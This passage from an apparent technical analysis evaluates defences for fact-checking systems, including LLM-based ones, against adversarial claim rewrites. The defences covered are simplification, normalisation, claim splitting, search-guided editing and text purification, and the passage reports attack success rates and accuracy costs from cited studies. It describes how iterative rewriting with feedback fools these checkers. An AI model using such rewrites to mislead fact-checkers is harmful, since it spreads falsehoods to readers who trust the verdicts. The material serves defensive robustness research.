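On Sonar, the attack had succeeded on 88 claims and failed on 353. Simplification could correct the 88 wrong verdicts but could not change any of the 353 right ones to wrong. If simplifying had made the attack succeed on 5% of the 353, or about 18 claims, the success rate after simplification would have been 14.5% instead of 10.43%, and the relative reduction would have fallen from 48% to 27%.

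Neither version explains why the two sets of totals differ. The most likely reason is that the researchers ran each checker again before the attack and got slightly different verdicts. If so, ICL's accuracy on the same claims changed from 71.2% to 73.8% between runs, with no attack or defence applied.

Variation of that kind also affects the defence results. If a checker misjudged 2% of rewrites purely at random, the attack would succeed within its ten tries on about 18% of claims, which is close to Sonar's rate. Nearly all of those successful rewrites would fail if submitted again, with or without a simplifier.

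Chance of that sort can't account for all 88 successes on Sonar, because it would have left about two of them on a second run, and 46 remained. The other 42 failed, but neither version reports a repeat run on the undefended system, so there is no way to tell how many of those the simplifier stopped.

Neither version reports an attack on a system with the simplifier already in place. The rates before simplification come from an attacker with up to ten tries and feedback after each one, while the rates afterwards come from resubmitting a single finished rewrite developed against the undefended system. The extra tries matter, since Bethany and colleagues report that the attack had reached only 60% to 75% of its final success after four tries. An attacker who had all ten tries, with feedback, against the defended system would probably do better than the published rates.

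The largest gap for an operator is accuracy on unaltered claims. Neither version reports verdict counts for these claims with the simplifier switched on, so it is unknown how much accuracy, if any, the four systems would lose on them. Bethany and colleagues leave a comprehensive evaluation of defences to future work.

### How much attack traffic would justify it

Even without measuring how much accuracy simplification loses on untouched claims, an operator can work out how large a loss would be tolerable. ICL judges 71.2% of untouched claims correctly. The attack lowers its accuracy on attacked claims to 49.6%, and simplification raises it to 63.7%, a gain of about 14 percentage points. This assumes that simplification doesn't make any of the other correct verdicts wrong, which the experiment did not test.

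If the simplifier lost 2 points on clean claims, the break-even share would be 2 ÷ (2 + 14.1), so about 12% of incoming claims would have to be adversarial rewrites for the defence's gains to offset that loss. The table gives the same calculation for each system and for three possible losses on clean claims.

| System | Gain on attacked claims, in points | Break-even share, clean cost of 1 point | Clean cost of 2 points | Clean cost of 5 points |
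|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 14.1 | 7% | 12% | 26% |
| Verifact | 16.1 | 6% | 11% | 24% |
| Perplexity's Sonar system | 8.2 | 11% | 20% | 38% |
| ClaimBuster | 23.6 | 4% | 8% | 17% |

Sonar needs the most attack traffic to justify simplification because the attack damaged it least. An operator whose checker already resists rewriting has less to gain from simplification, and so can tolerate only a smaller loss on honest claims.

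These thresholds are probably too low. If simplification also made wrong 2 points' worth of the verdicts that had stayed correct under the attack on ICL, the gain would shrink to about 12 points and the threshold would rise from 12% to 14%. If half of the measured gain came from chance differences between runs, the threshold would be 22%.

To measure how much accuracy is lost on clean claims, the operator would have to run the system several times with the simplifier and several times without it, on the same true and false claims, and compare the averages. If ICL's accuracy really did move by 2.6 points between two runs on the same claims, comparing one run of each version could easily miss a 2-point loss or show one that isn't there.

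## What simplification does to honest claims

An operator who simplifies every incoming claim will mostly simplify honest ones. Bethany and Chiang did not measure how this affects accuracy. The closest evidence comes from researchers who simplified ordinary text for other reasons, and none of them ran a complete fact-checking system with its own search.

### How often the label changes

In *Simpler becomes Harder*, Anschütz, Mosca and Groh (2024) tested whether text classifiers give a sentence and its simplified version the same label. They used six collections of sentence pairs in English, German and Italian. People had either written the simplified versions or matched them to the originals. Ten ready-made classifiers labelled both versions for features such as topic, sentiment, emotion or fake news. The label changed for about 20% of sentences on average, and for up to 50% on Newsela, a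 collection of English news stories that professional editors rewrote at four levels of difficulty. Labels changed more often when the simplification was stronger.

The fake-news results are the closest to fact-checking. The English fake-news classifier, a RoBERTa model with a reported accuracy of 100% on its own benchmark, also changed its labels more often as the simplification got stronger. The researchers ran an eleventh model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on 1,000 Newsela sentences per level, and its fake-news labels changed far less often. They give these rates only in charts. On sentiment and emotion, GPT-3.5 was only slightly steadier than the small classifiers.

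Both models had to judge the sentence by its wording because they had no evidence to compare it with. They reacted partly to names. When the researchers replaced every name with the same placeholder in both versions, the small classifier's fake-news labels changed less often. A checker that reads evidence should depend less on such cues, though this experiment can't show by how much.

Simplification can change many of a checker's verdicts on honest claims while lowering its accuracy only slightly. Suppose it changes 200 of 1,000 true-or-false verdicts, 110 from right to wrong and 90 from wrong to right. The change rate is 20%, but accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points. Anschütz and colleagues did not compare the labels with the truth, so we can't tell how many of the changes they found were in each direction.

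Sometimes a classifier gives the original and simplified sentences different verdicts and both are right, because the two sentences make different claims. For *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) had people compare sentence pairs from Newsela's simplest level. In 42.9% of the test pairs, the simplified sentence had lost the main idea of the original. In one pair, a creative director's remark about hidden costs became a statement that his company had projects in China and Asia. Because the editors were rewriting whole articles, the missing idea may have moved to a neighbouring sentence, but a classifier that reads one sentence at a time would miss it. On Wikilarge, which pairs sentences from Wikipedia with Simple English Wikipedia, the figure was 3.5%.

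Anschütz and colleagues accept that such errors may explain some of the label changes they found. The errors probably don't explain all of them, because the amount of text changed correlated only weakly (about 0.34) with the number of classifiers that switched labels.

### Simplifying the input or the training data

Van, Tang and Surdeanu (2021) give a better estimate of how much accuracy simplification loses on honest claims in *How May I Help You?*, because they compared the classifier's answers with the correct ones. One of their two tasks was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what a fact-checking system does when it compares evidence with a claim. They trained a BERT classifier on MNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs, and then simplified both sentences of each test pair with either ACCESS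 (2019) or NTS (2017).

| Simplifier | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy on simplified text | Accuracy on original text after training with some simplified examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS | 82.78% | 71.10% | 83.37% |
| NTS | 82.78% | 33.25% | 83.43% |

Simplifying the input with ACCESS lowered the classifier's score by 11.7 points. In one error, ACCESS changed "Tourism is not very big in Spain" to "Tourism is very big in Spain", and the classifier's answer switched from "contradicts" to "implies".

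Simplifying claims with NTS lowered the classifier's score by 49.5 points, to chance level for three possible answers. I would not read much into that number, because NTS kept closer to the original wording than ACCESS did, and training on some of its output barely raised the score on simplified text.

 Either the simplified text had become unusable or something went wrong in the set-up, so the ACCESS result is the more useful warning.

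Simplified text was more useful as training data than as input. Adding simplified copies of 5% or 10% of the training examples, while leaving the test sentences unchanged, raised accuracy by about 0.6 points. On the other task, identifying how two people or things named in a sentence are related, adding simplified training examples raised the score by 0.7 to 2.0 points out of 100, while simplifying the input lowered it by 1.4 to 2.8.

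If simplification lowered a fact-checking system's score on honest claims by 11.7 points, it would rarely be worth using. About 45% of incoming claims would have to be attacks before the 14-point gain on attacked claims for ICL made up for the loss. But the 11.7-point figure may not apply here, because ACCESS and NTS are much older than GPT-4o, and Van and colleagues simplified the evidence as well as the claim. *Text Simplification for Comprehension-based Question-Answering* (2021) cites earlier studies in which simplified input improved machine translation and information extraction.

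### What language models get wrong

Wu and Arase (2024), in *An In-depth Evaluation of GPT-4 in Sentence Simplification with Error-based Human Assessment*, had three annotators check 900 sentences that GPT-4 had simplified. The annotators discussed each case until they agreed, and found at least one error in 182 sentences (20%). Many of these errors would not matter to a fact-checker, because GPT-4 had only replaced an easy word with a harder one.

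By the published counts, between 8% and 12% of sentences had a more serious error. Of the 107 such errors, 83 changed the meaning, 14 replaced a name with something vague and 10 added something wrong or unrelated. In one example, a football club hired "first famed Colombian trainer Francisco Maturana, and then Julio César Falcioni". The simplified version called both men Colombian, but the original used the word only for Maturana.

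Scientific text produced far more errors. Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, collected 2,659 annotations of sentences that language models had simplified for a 2024 competition. Annotators marked some kind of error in 69% of cases, including faults of grammar and format. The errors most relevant to a fact-checker were these:

| Error | Share of annotations |
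|---|---|
| Important content lost | 19.6% |
| New content that did not belong | 15.7% |
| Content that contradicted the original | 13.5% |
| A term replaced by one that was too broad | 11.5% |
| A term replaced by one that was too narrow | 5.1% |

One sentence can have several of these errors. The annotators also agreed only slightly better than chance on some categories, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

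The most common error depends on the text. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), language models rewrote citizens' contributions to public consultations to make them clearer. Of the errors that annotators found, 72% were analysis or conclusions the citizen had not expressed, even when the instructions forbade adding anything, and only 12% were misreadings or omissions. A fact-checking system given a rewrite with an added conclusion would judge a claim that the original writer never made.

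Some evidence suggests that good simplifiers do better than this. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports that the most fluent systems in a competition to put biomedical abstracts into plain language were generally also highly factual. Some newer models also edit very lightly. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's versions of 47 summaries scored 0.949 out of 1 for word overlap with the originals. Light editing should do less damage, but it would also leave more of an adversarial rewrite in place.

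Error rates like these can give a rough estimate of how much accuracy simplification loses on honest claims. If a simplifier changes the meaning of 10% of honest claims, and half of those changes turn a correct verdict into a wrong one, ICL would lose about 3.6 points from its clean accuracy of 71.2%, and the break-even share would be about 20%. The figure of one half is a guess, and the real one could be much higher or lower.

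Simplification would probably cause most of its errors on true claims, because changing one word can make a true claim false, while a false claim usually stays false when it loses or gains a detail. These errors could be easy to miss on LIAR-New, where only about 15% of claims count as true. If simplification caused new errors on one in ten true claims and on no false ones, overall accuracy would fall by just 1.5 points.

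### Hedges that honest speakers need

A simplifier might turn the invented claim "Some counties reportedly counted a few ballots twice" into "Counties counted ballots twice". The shorter version drops the limits on how many counties and ballots were involved, and the signal that the speaker is passing on a report. If two counties told reporters that they had counted 14 ballots twice, the original is true, but the simplified version is at best misleading.

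The same thing can happen to a number, a date or a quoted source. All the claims in the table are invented.

| Honest claim | Simplified version | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,950 homes lost power. | 2,000 homes lost power. | 1,962 homes lost power. |
| The bridge was due to open in June 2024. | The bridge opened in June 2024. | Officials planned for June, but the bridge opened in September. |
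| The union says the factory will cut 300 jobs. | The factory will cut 300 jobs. | The union said so, and the company denies it. |

Each original claim is true, but a careful checker would reject the simplified version or say that there isn't enough evidence to decide. Simplification can also make a false claim true. If someone falsely claims that a ministry announced a recall, deleting the mention of the ministry may leave a true statement that there was a recall.

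Language models do make such changes. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Summaries most often broadened a finding by dropping a quantity, much as "some counties" became "counties". Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 stated a broad conclusion of the kind the study counted, but 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries did. When the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, broadened findings more often than ChatGPT-4o, while the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. A summary has to leave things out, so a simplifier working on one sentence should broaden claims less often than these figures suggest.

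Hedges can also weaken over several rewrites. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) gives an example from medical reports, in which "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". One pass through a simplifier may do less harm, but other tools may already have rewritten the claim before it reaches the simplifier.

The simplifier that Bethany and Chiang tested had instructions to keep the exact meaning and to remove "ambiguous qualifiers". These instructions conflict on the ballot claim, as they did on the flu rumour, because "some" and "reportedly" are part of what the speaker means, even though they are also typical of successful attacks.

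Better instructions can't fully solve this, because an attacker could add hedges to the false claim "Counties counted ballots twice" and arrive at exactly the same sentence as the honest speaker. A simplifier given only that sentence has to treat both people alike. If it removes the hedges, it exposes the attacker's falsehood but also misrepresents the honest speaker.

The operator therefore has to decide whether the verdict applies to the sentence as written or to the impression readers may take from it. If it applies to the sentence, the hedges should stay, and "true" is the right answer for both people. If it applies to the impression, the system can check the blunter claim, but it should show readers the wording it judged. Otherwise someone who wrote "some counties" will see a "false" label on a statement they never made.

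### Safeguards for a simplifier

A system can check whether the original and simplified claims imply each other. When "four public schools" becomes "four schools", the original implies the simplified claim, since closing four public schools means closing four schools, but the simplified claim doesn't imply the original. The reverse is true when "at least 1,950" becomes "2,000", so a test in only one direction would miss one of these errors. If either test fails, the system can use the original claim.

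A strict version of this check would also stop the simplifier from removing an attacker's hedge, because that edit changes what the sentence implies. The simplifier could still replace hard words and simplify long sentences. Nobody has measured how much of the 40% to 65% reduction in attack success would remain with only those edits, because Bethany and Chiang do not report which edits stopped the attacks.

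A similarity score is a poor substitute for testing implication in both directions. Devaraj and colleagues found that BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, correlated strongly with lost content (−0.75) but only weakly with altered content (−0.13). A similarity threshold could easily miss the change in their example, where a shelter's 100 cats become 200. Models that test implication also make mistakes. AtomEval uses one and still let some invalid rewrites through.

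Numbers, dates, names and negations need separate protection. The system can replace them with placeholders before simplifying and restore them afterwards, or it can compare the two versions and reject any simplification in which they differ. Van and colleagues used a simple form of this when identifying relations, keeping the original sentence whenever the simplification had lost one of the two names. The losses of 1.4 to 2.8 points occurred even with that safeguard. Protecting "1,950" and "June 2024" would not have preserved "at least" or "due to", so the protected items should also include words that limit a quantity, mark a plan or name a speaker.

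The simplifier's settings also affect how broad its conclusions are. In the Peters and Chin-Yee study, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower when the models ran at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. Another approach is to generate several versions and keep the best. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) describes a simplification competition entry based on the observation that quality varies substantially between attempts. The two approaches don't combine well, because at temperature 0 the attempts will be nearly identical.

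The system should keep the original claim alongside the simplified one. It can search for evidence with both versions but compare that evidence only with the original, so that a dropped hedge affects the search but not the final comparison. The comparison then loses any benefit of plainer wording. Alternatively, the operator could have the system judge both versions and treat a disagreement as a warning. Anyone reviewing the case could then read the speaker's own words.

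## Rewriting claims so that the search finds evidence

After simplification, attacks on ClaimBuster still succeeded 58% of the time, probably because its keyword search kept missing the evidence. Plainer wording helps a search only if it happens to restore the words that the evidence uses. The operator can also rewrite the claim specifically for the search in three ways: reduce it to its bare assertion, split it into parts and look each one up, or edit it repeatedly based on the search results.

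### One claim, three remedies

An invented example is the false claim "The Tarn Bridge in Eastmere opened in 1998 and cost twice its budget". In this example, an encyclopedia records that the bridge opened in 1998 but cost $62 million against a budget of $60 million. A convoluted version of the claim might read: "It is widely understood that the crossing linking Eastmere to its island suburb, which reportedly welcomed its first motorists in the closing years of the last century, ended up requiring roughly twice the sum officials had set aside."

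Claim normalisation turns a wordy post into the short statement that a fact-checker would check. Here a language model might produce "The crossing between Eastmere and its island suburb opened in the late 1990s and cost about twice its budget". The words "opened", "cost" and "budget" now match the encyclopedia. Unlike a simplifier, which tries to keep everything in the sentence, a normaliser keeps only the assertion. Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov (2023), who proposed the method in *From Chaos to Clarity*, point out that there is no single correct result because fact-checking organisations follow different editorial rules. The bridge's name is still missing, so a search for "crossing" may return articles about a ferry.

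Splitting turns the normalised claim into parts that the system can look up separately:

- A crossing links Eastmere to its island suburb.
- The crossing between Eastmere and its island suburb opened in the late 1990s.
- The crossing between Eastmere and its island suburb cost about twice its budget.

Each part has to name the crossing, since "The crossing cost about twice its budget" could match pages about any bridge that went over budget. Searching for each part separately keeps pages about the opening from displacing pages about the cost. The system can then judge each part and call the claim true only if every part is true, or it can pool the evidence and judge the whole claim once. In this example, the claim is false because the third part is false.

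In the third remedy, a language model edits a part after reading the search results. Suppose the search for the cost finds only that the Tarn Bridge joins Eastmere to its island suburb. The model then rewrites the part as "The Tarn Bridge in Eastmere cost about twice its budget", and a second search using the name finds the two cost figures. The other remedies could restore the name only if the model already knew it. But if the first search returns a passage about the ferry, the model may insert the ferry's name, and the second search will look for the wrong thing.

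### Normalising claims to find earlier fact-checks

The best measurements of normalisation come from claim matching, which looks for an existing fact-check that covers an incoming claim. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o edit claims in ways that social media users do, and had a second copy reject edits that no longer fitted the original fact-check. They measured how far the right fact-check fell in the search results. A claim with one matching fact-check scores 1 divided by that fact-check's rank, or 0 if it is outside the top 20.

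The table shows how much the heavier version of each edit changes the average score, in hundredths. It compares mpnet, a small search model, with NV-Embed, which has about 60 times as many parameters.

| Edit | mpnet, short fact-checks | mpnet, full articles | NV-Embed, short fact-checks | NV-Embed, full articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Typos and slang | −8.4 | −11.2 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
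| Double negation | −4.2 | −0.8 | −2.4 | −1.2 |
| All names replaced | −9.8 | −3.7 | −0.3 | −13.0 |
| Rewrite by a language model | +1.8 | −9.2 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | −8.5 | −8.6 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

Other search models had different weaknesses. On short fact-checks, capital letters lowered one model's score by 35 points, and a single negation lowered another's by 27. Re-sorting the top 50 results with a slower model helped, but with mpnet the combined search still scored 4.7 points lower on claims with typos and 6.3 points lower on claims in Nigerian Pidgin.

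These losses are much smaller than the 44 to 54 point drop in recall that vague wording caused in the persuasion experiments, though the measures differ. The edits also had a different purpose. GPT-4o was imitating ordinary users rather than trying to fool a fact-checker, so the results don't show how well the remedies would work against an attacker.

Finding the right fact-check also doesn't guarantee the right verdict. Magomere and colleagues count a negated claim as a valid edit because the same fact-check still applies to it. A system that copied the original claim's verdict onto the negated claim could give the opposite of the correct answer.

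The researchers tried three remedies on mpnet. Fine-tuning trained it further on claims paired with their fact-checks. Distillation trained it to represent an edited claim the same way as the original. Normalisation left the model unchanged and used GPT-4o to restate each claim before the search. Each cell below gives the score on unedited claims, then on edited ones.

| Edit | No remedy | Distillation | Fine-tuning | Normalisation | Fine-tuning and normalisation | All three |
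|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.76 → 0.68 | 0.83 → 0.73 | 0.90 → 0.77 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.88 |
| Negation | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.90 → 0.85 |
| Names replaced | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.83 → 0.77 | 0.89 → 0.80 | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.89 → 0.89 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.74 → 0.65 | 0.81 → 0.80 | 0.88 → 0.80 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.87 |

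Normalisation alone nearly closed the gap between edited and unedited claims without lowering the score on unedited ones. Fine-tuning produced higher scores than normalisation, except on claims edited with typos, but left a gap of 5 to 13 points. The only clear loss on unedited claims came from combining the two, which lowered the score in the negation test from 0.90 to 0.85. That test had fewer than 200 claims, so some of the loss may be due to chance.

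NV-Embed scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on the same edited claims without any remedy, and normalising them first changed its scores by no more than 0.01. An operator who can run this larger search model may not need a normaliser for ordinary edits, although the model is slower and takes more storage.

Normalisation also helped on 721 claims from another source, mostly messages that people had sent to fact-checkers' WhatsApp tiplines. It raised mpnet's score from 0.53 to 0.58, and to 0.62 when combined with fine-tuning, compared with 0.64 for NV-Embed alone. Nobody had edited these messages for the experiment, so this is some evidence that normalising ordinary messages does not harm the search. But a normaliser can lose meaning, just as a simplifier can, and Magomere and colleagues did not test a classifier's verdicts on the normalised claims.

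They warn that calling a language model for every claim may add significant delay and expense, but give no figures for either. GPT-4o also refused to normalise two claims with sensitive political or religious content. A working system would need a fallback for such cases, and the simplest is to search with the original wording.

### What splitting does to the verdict

Splitting a claim gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it judges each part correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets every part right 90% of the time for two parts, 81% for four and 77% (0.95⁵) for five.

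If the system accepts a claim only when it accepts every part, errors mainly affect true claims. With an independent 5% chance of error on each part, it would reject 23% of true five-part claims. It would accept a five-part claim with one false part about 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.95⁴), because it would have to miss the false part and judge the other four correctly. Real errors often occur together, because one missing page can affect several parts. If they always did, all five verdicts would be right 95% of the time.

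The split itself can also be faulty. *VetScore* (2026) checked 120 splits by hand and found problems in 11, five of which slightly changed the meaning, although correcting the faulty splits made little difference to the final scores. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and people split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of parts, and ChatGPT produced more parts in 48 of them. The classifiers tested in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) did not perform best when claims were split into the smallest parts.

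Leaving a claim whole is also risky, because a classifier may accept it when the evidence supports only part of it. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found compound claims accepted this way. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one falsehood among several true statements.

Earlier studies differ on whether splitting claims improves verdicts overall, as Hu, Long and Wang (2024) note in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. In *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of numerical claims, splitting raised performance by 31.6% on claims that compare quantities. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), which also tested numerical claims, it lowered performance, mainly because sub-questions about side issues drew the language model's reasoning away from the point. For the bridge claim, asking whether the suburb is really on an island could be such a distraction.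 In the *MiniCheck* (2024) experiments, splitting barely changed GPT-4's results and had mixed effects on smaller checkers, but it multiplied running time and cost by two to four.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the disagreement. The researchers split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 parts. Annotators labelled each part true, false or unverified and marked the sentences that justified the label. The researchers then gave the language model Qwen3-14B different combinations of this material and asked whether the whole rumour was true. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives true and false claims equal weight.

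| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole claim with all its evidence | 56.4 |
| Parts with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 58.7 |
| Parts with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 62.7 |
| Parts without labels, each with its own evidence | 54.9 |
| Parts with Qwen's own labels, each with its own evidence | 59.6 |
| Parts with Qwen's own labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 43.4 |

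The 6.3-point gain in the third row required people to label the parts and match the evidence to them, which no automated system can count on. The last row is the closest to what an operator would get from a simple splitting system, and its score is 13 points lower than when the claim is judged whole, though the exact difference is uncertain because the last two rows come from a smaller test set. Splitting also lowered the score by 6.7 points on MMM-Fact, a collection of claims with several sources each, when the model got the full evidence with every part and no labels. On COVID-Fact, a set of health claims, the score fell by about one point, which could be due to chance.

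When Qwen called a part true or false and the part had a definite answer, it was right 65% of the time, well below the 95% used in the arithmetic above. At that rate, it would get all three parts of a typical rumour right 27% of the time if its errors were independent.

Akhter and colleagues argue that a labeller should use "unverified" when in doubt, because a wrong label does more damage than a missing one. Their evidence is thin. A more cautious labeller, which used "unverified" for 35% of parts compared with Qwen's 16%, led to almost the same final scores even though it was worse at labelling the parts. This fits the argument, but the cautious labeller's results varied widely between runs.

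### Editing with the search results in hand

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SUCEA*, combined splitting with editing and tested the combination on claims that people had written to deceive. Their system needs no training and works in three stages:

1. A language model splits the claim and fills in missing subjects, so that each part makes sense on its own.
2. The system searches Wikipedia for each part. The model then edits the part using the passages it found, adding missing names, numbers and places, and the system searches again.
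3. The model ranks the passages from all the parts, keeps the best ones and uses them to judge the original claim.

The third stage has to judge the original claim because the editing instructions tell the model to correct factual mistakes. In the bridge example, the model might change "about twice its budget" to "slightly more than its budget". This edit would help the search, but a system that judged the edited claim would return "true". Judging the original once also avoids compounding errors from separate verdicts.

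The main test used 200 claims, about half of them true, from FoolMeTwice, a collection from a game in which players wrote claims to fool one another. One comparison system searches once with the claim as written, and the other four split claims without editing them. "Evidence found" is the share of claims for which at least one relevant passage appeared in the top ten search results.

| Search and language model | Evidence found, plain → SUCEA | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, best splitting system | Accuracy, SUCEA |
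|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, GPT-4o-mini | 23.5% → 33.5% | 61.5% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Keywords, Llama-3.1-70B | 23.5% → 34.5% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 69.0% |
| Meaning, GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% → 54.0% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Meaning, Llama-3.1-70B | 47.5% → 51.0% | 65.5% | 70.5% | 73.5% |

SUCEA scored 7 to 8 points higher than the plain system in all four settings. Better search may not explain the whole gain, because with Llama and search by meaning, SUCEA found evidence for only 7 more claims than the plain system but gave the right verdict on 16 more. Some passages may have been useful without counting as relevant, and the model may have answered some claims from its own knowledge. The test was also small, so chance could have affected the size of the gain. If SUCEA corrected 26 wrong verdicts in that setting and got 10 wrong that the plain system got right, the 95% interval for the 8-point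 gain would run from about 2 to 14 points.

The gain did not come from simply rejecting more claims. In the same setting, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.1% on true claims and from 79.4% to 88.7% on false ones. (Those figures imply an overall accuracy of 76% rather than the published 73.5%, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

To see which stage mattered, Liu, Zhao and colleagues removed one at a time and measured how often the search still found evidence.

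| Version | Keywords, GPT-4o-mini | Keywords, Llama | Meaning, GPT-4o-mini | Meaning, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SUCEA | 33.5% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 51.0% |
| Without editing | 26.0% | 28.5% | 53.0% | 49.5% |
| Without splitting | 32.5% | 27.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Editing without seeing any passages | 25.0% | 26.5% | 51.5% | 50.5% |

Editing mattered most for keyword search, where it helped only when the model could see what the first search had found. Editing without seeing those results, the version most like simplification, did slightly worse than no editing. This supports the idea that simplification does little for a failed keyword search. The researchers did not repeat the comparison for verdicts, so it is unclear how much each stage added to accuracy.

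In a sample of 50 edits, 6% contained invented information. A review of 50 failures found three recurring problems: parts too small to search for, edits that drew on the model's own knowledge and misdirected the search, and edits that copied too much of the retrieved text.

The researchers don't report running time or the number of calls to the language model. Based on the procedure, a claim with three parts needs at least seven calls and six searches, compared with one of each for the plain system. Further rounds of searching and editing found more evidence, but most of the improvement came in the early rounds.

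It is unknown whether SUCEA lowers accuracy on unaltered claims, because nobody has run it on the same claims before and after an adversarial rewrite. The closest evidence is a test on 358 claims from WiCE, a collection of longer statements not written to deceive. SUCEA raised accuracy there from 33.7% to 39.0% with GPT-4o-mini and search by meaning. But 60% of those claims are labelled "partially supported", so a system that always gave that answer would have scored about 60%.

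## Paraphrasing, repairing and randomly perturbing the input

Normalising, splitting and editing a claim help a fact-checking system find the right evidence, but an adversarial rewrite can still mislead the classifier. Two older kinds of defence alter the text to protect the classifier. One tries to repair the attacker's changes, and the other makes many randomly altered copies of the text and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions for them. Researchers developed both mainly against word-level attacks, on tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative, so only some of their results carry over to rewritten claims.

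### Masking words and filling them in again

A word-level attack usually changes only some of the words in a text. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) uses the surrounding words to repair the changed ones. The system blanks out random words, inserts some extra blanks, and has BERT fill each blank with a word that suits the context. It makes ten copies this way, so an attacker's synonym disappears from some copies and stays in others. The classifier scores each copy, and the system averages the scores.

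The researchers tested the method on IMDB film reviews, which average 220 words, and on AG News, a collection of news items of about 40 words each that a classifier sorts into four topics. They attacked the defended system with TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, and let it choose from either 12 or 50 candidates for each word. The table gives the accuracy of a BERT classifier.

| Text | No defence | With repair |
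|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, untouched | 94.1% | 93.0% |
| Film reviews, 12 candidates | 20.4% | 81.5% |
| Film reviews, 50 candidates | 2.8% | 51.0% |
| News items, untouched | 92.0% | 90.6% |
| News items, 12 candidates | 32.8% | 61.5% |
| News items, 50 candidates | 19.4% | 34.9% |

Performance on unaltered text fell by 1.1 points on reviews and 1.4 on news. Most claims are shorter than either kind of text, and repair worked better on the long reviews, probably because they leave more intact text to work from.

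These results also include the effect of retraining the classifier together with BERT. A smaller test on 100 reviews separated the effect of repair from that of retraining. Under the 12-candidate attack, accuracy was 10% with no defence, 72% with repair and an ordinary classifier, and 86% with repair and retraining. With one repaired copy instead of ten, the ordinary classifier scored 20%, so most of the protection came from averaging over the copies.

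The repaired texts often differed greatly from the originals. In a published example, the attack changed a reviewer's "suburbs" to "city", and none of the four repaired copies changed it back. Two of the copies also turned the reviewer's powerboards into skateboards. The classifier only had to detect that the review was positive, which was still clear, but a fact-checking system has to check the details. If the repair step blanks out "four" in "The city closed four public schools last year", the rest of the sentence doesn't indicate whether BERT should fill the gap with "four", "two" or "several".

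In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) report that a similar method also works against misspellings. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) proposes having a large language model repair the text directly, which makes repair much like paraphrasing.

### A rewriter trained to undo attacks

For the defence in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, the researchers attacked every text in a training set with TextFooler, then trained T5, a text-generating model, to restore the originals. They also included half-finished attacks and untouched texts that the model had to copy unchanged. Training on this copying probably explains why the rewriter did so little harm to text that had not been attacked.

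The table shows attack success rates calculated from the published "adversarial accuracy". SST-2 is a collection of short extracts from film reviews, and MNLI is the collection of sentence pairs used in the simplification experiments.

| Task | Clean accuracy, without → with the rewriter | TextFooler's success rate, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Film review extracts (SST-2) | 92.4% → 92.0% | 95.2% → 76.0% |
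| News topics (AG News) | 94.9% → 94.7% | 81.8% → 27.0% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 83.5% → 83.0% | 98.9% → 83.9% |
| Sentence pairs, rewriter trained on SST-2 | 83.5% → 83.2% | 98.9% → 97.2% |

MNLI is the closest of these tasks to fact-checking, and the rewriter helped least there. How much it helped also depended on the attack. Against BAE, which uses BERT to choose replacement words, the success rate on MNLI fell only from 80.7% to 79.6%. Because the rewriter lowered accuracy on unattacked inputs by half a point, it would raise overall accuracy only if attacks made up more than about 4% of inputs for TextFooler, or about 38% for BAE. Both thresholds are rough, because half a point on 1,000 sentence pairs is a net change of five answers.

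The last row suggests that an operator would have to train the rewriter on claims, since one trained on film reviews barely helped with sentence pairs. A larger rewriter might help too. On SST-2, five attacks succeeded 70.6% of the time on average with the standard T5 and 54.1% with a version about 14 times the size, with no further loss of accuracy on unaltered text. Rewriting also takes time. A verdict took 95 milliseconds with the standard rewriter, compared with 22 for a classifier that the researchers had retrained to resist attacks.

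All five attacks changed only words or characters. A synonym takes the place of the original word, so the model has a specific error to correct. But if a rewrite refers only to "the species", no amount of training will enable the model to recover the fact that the original claim was about the Malaysian plover.

### Paraphrasing whole-text rewrites

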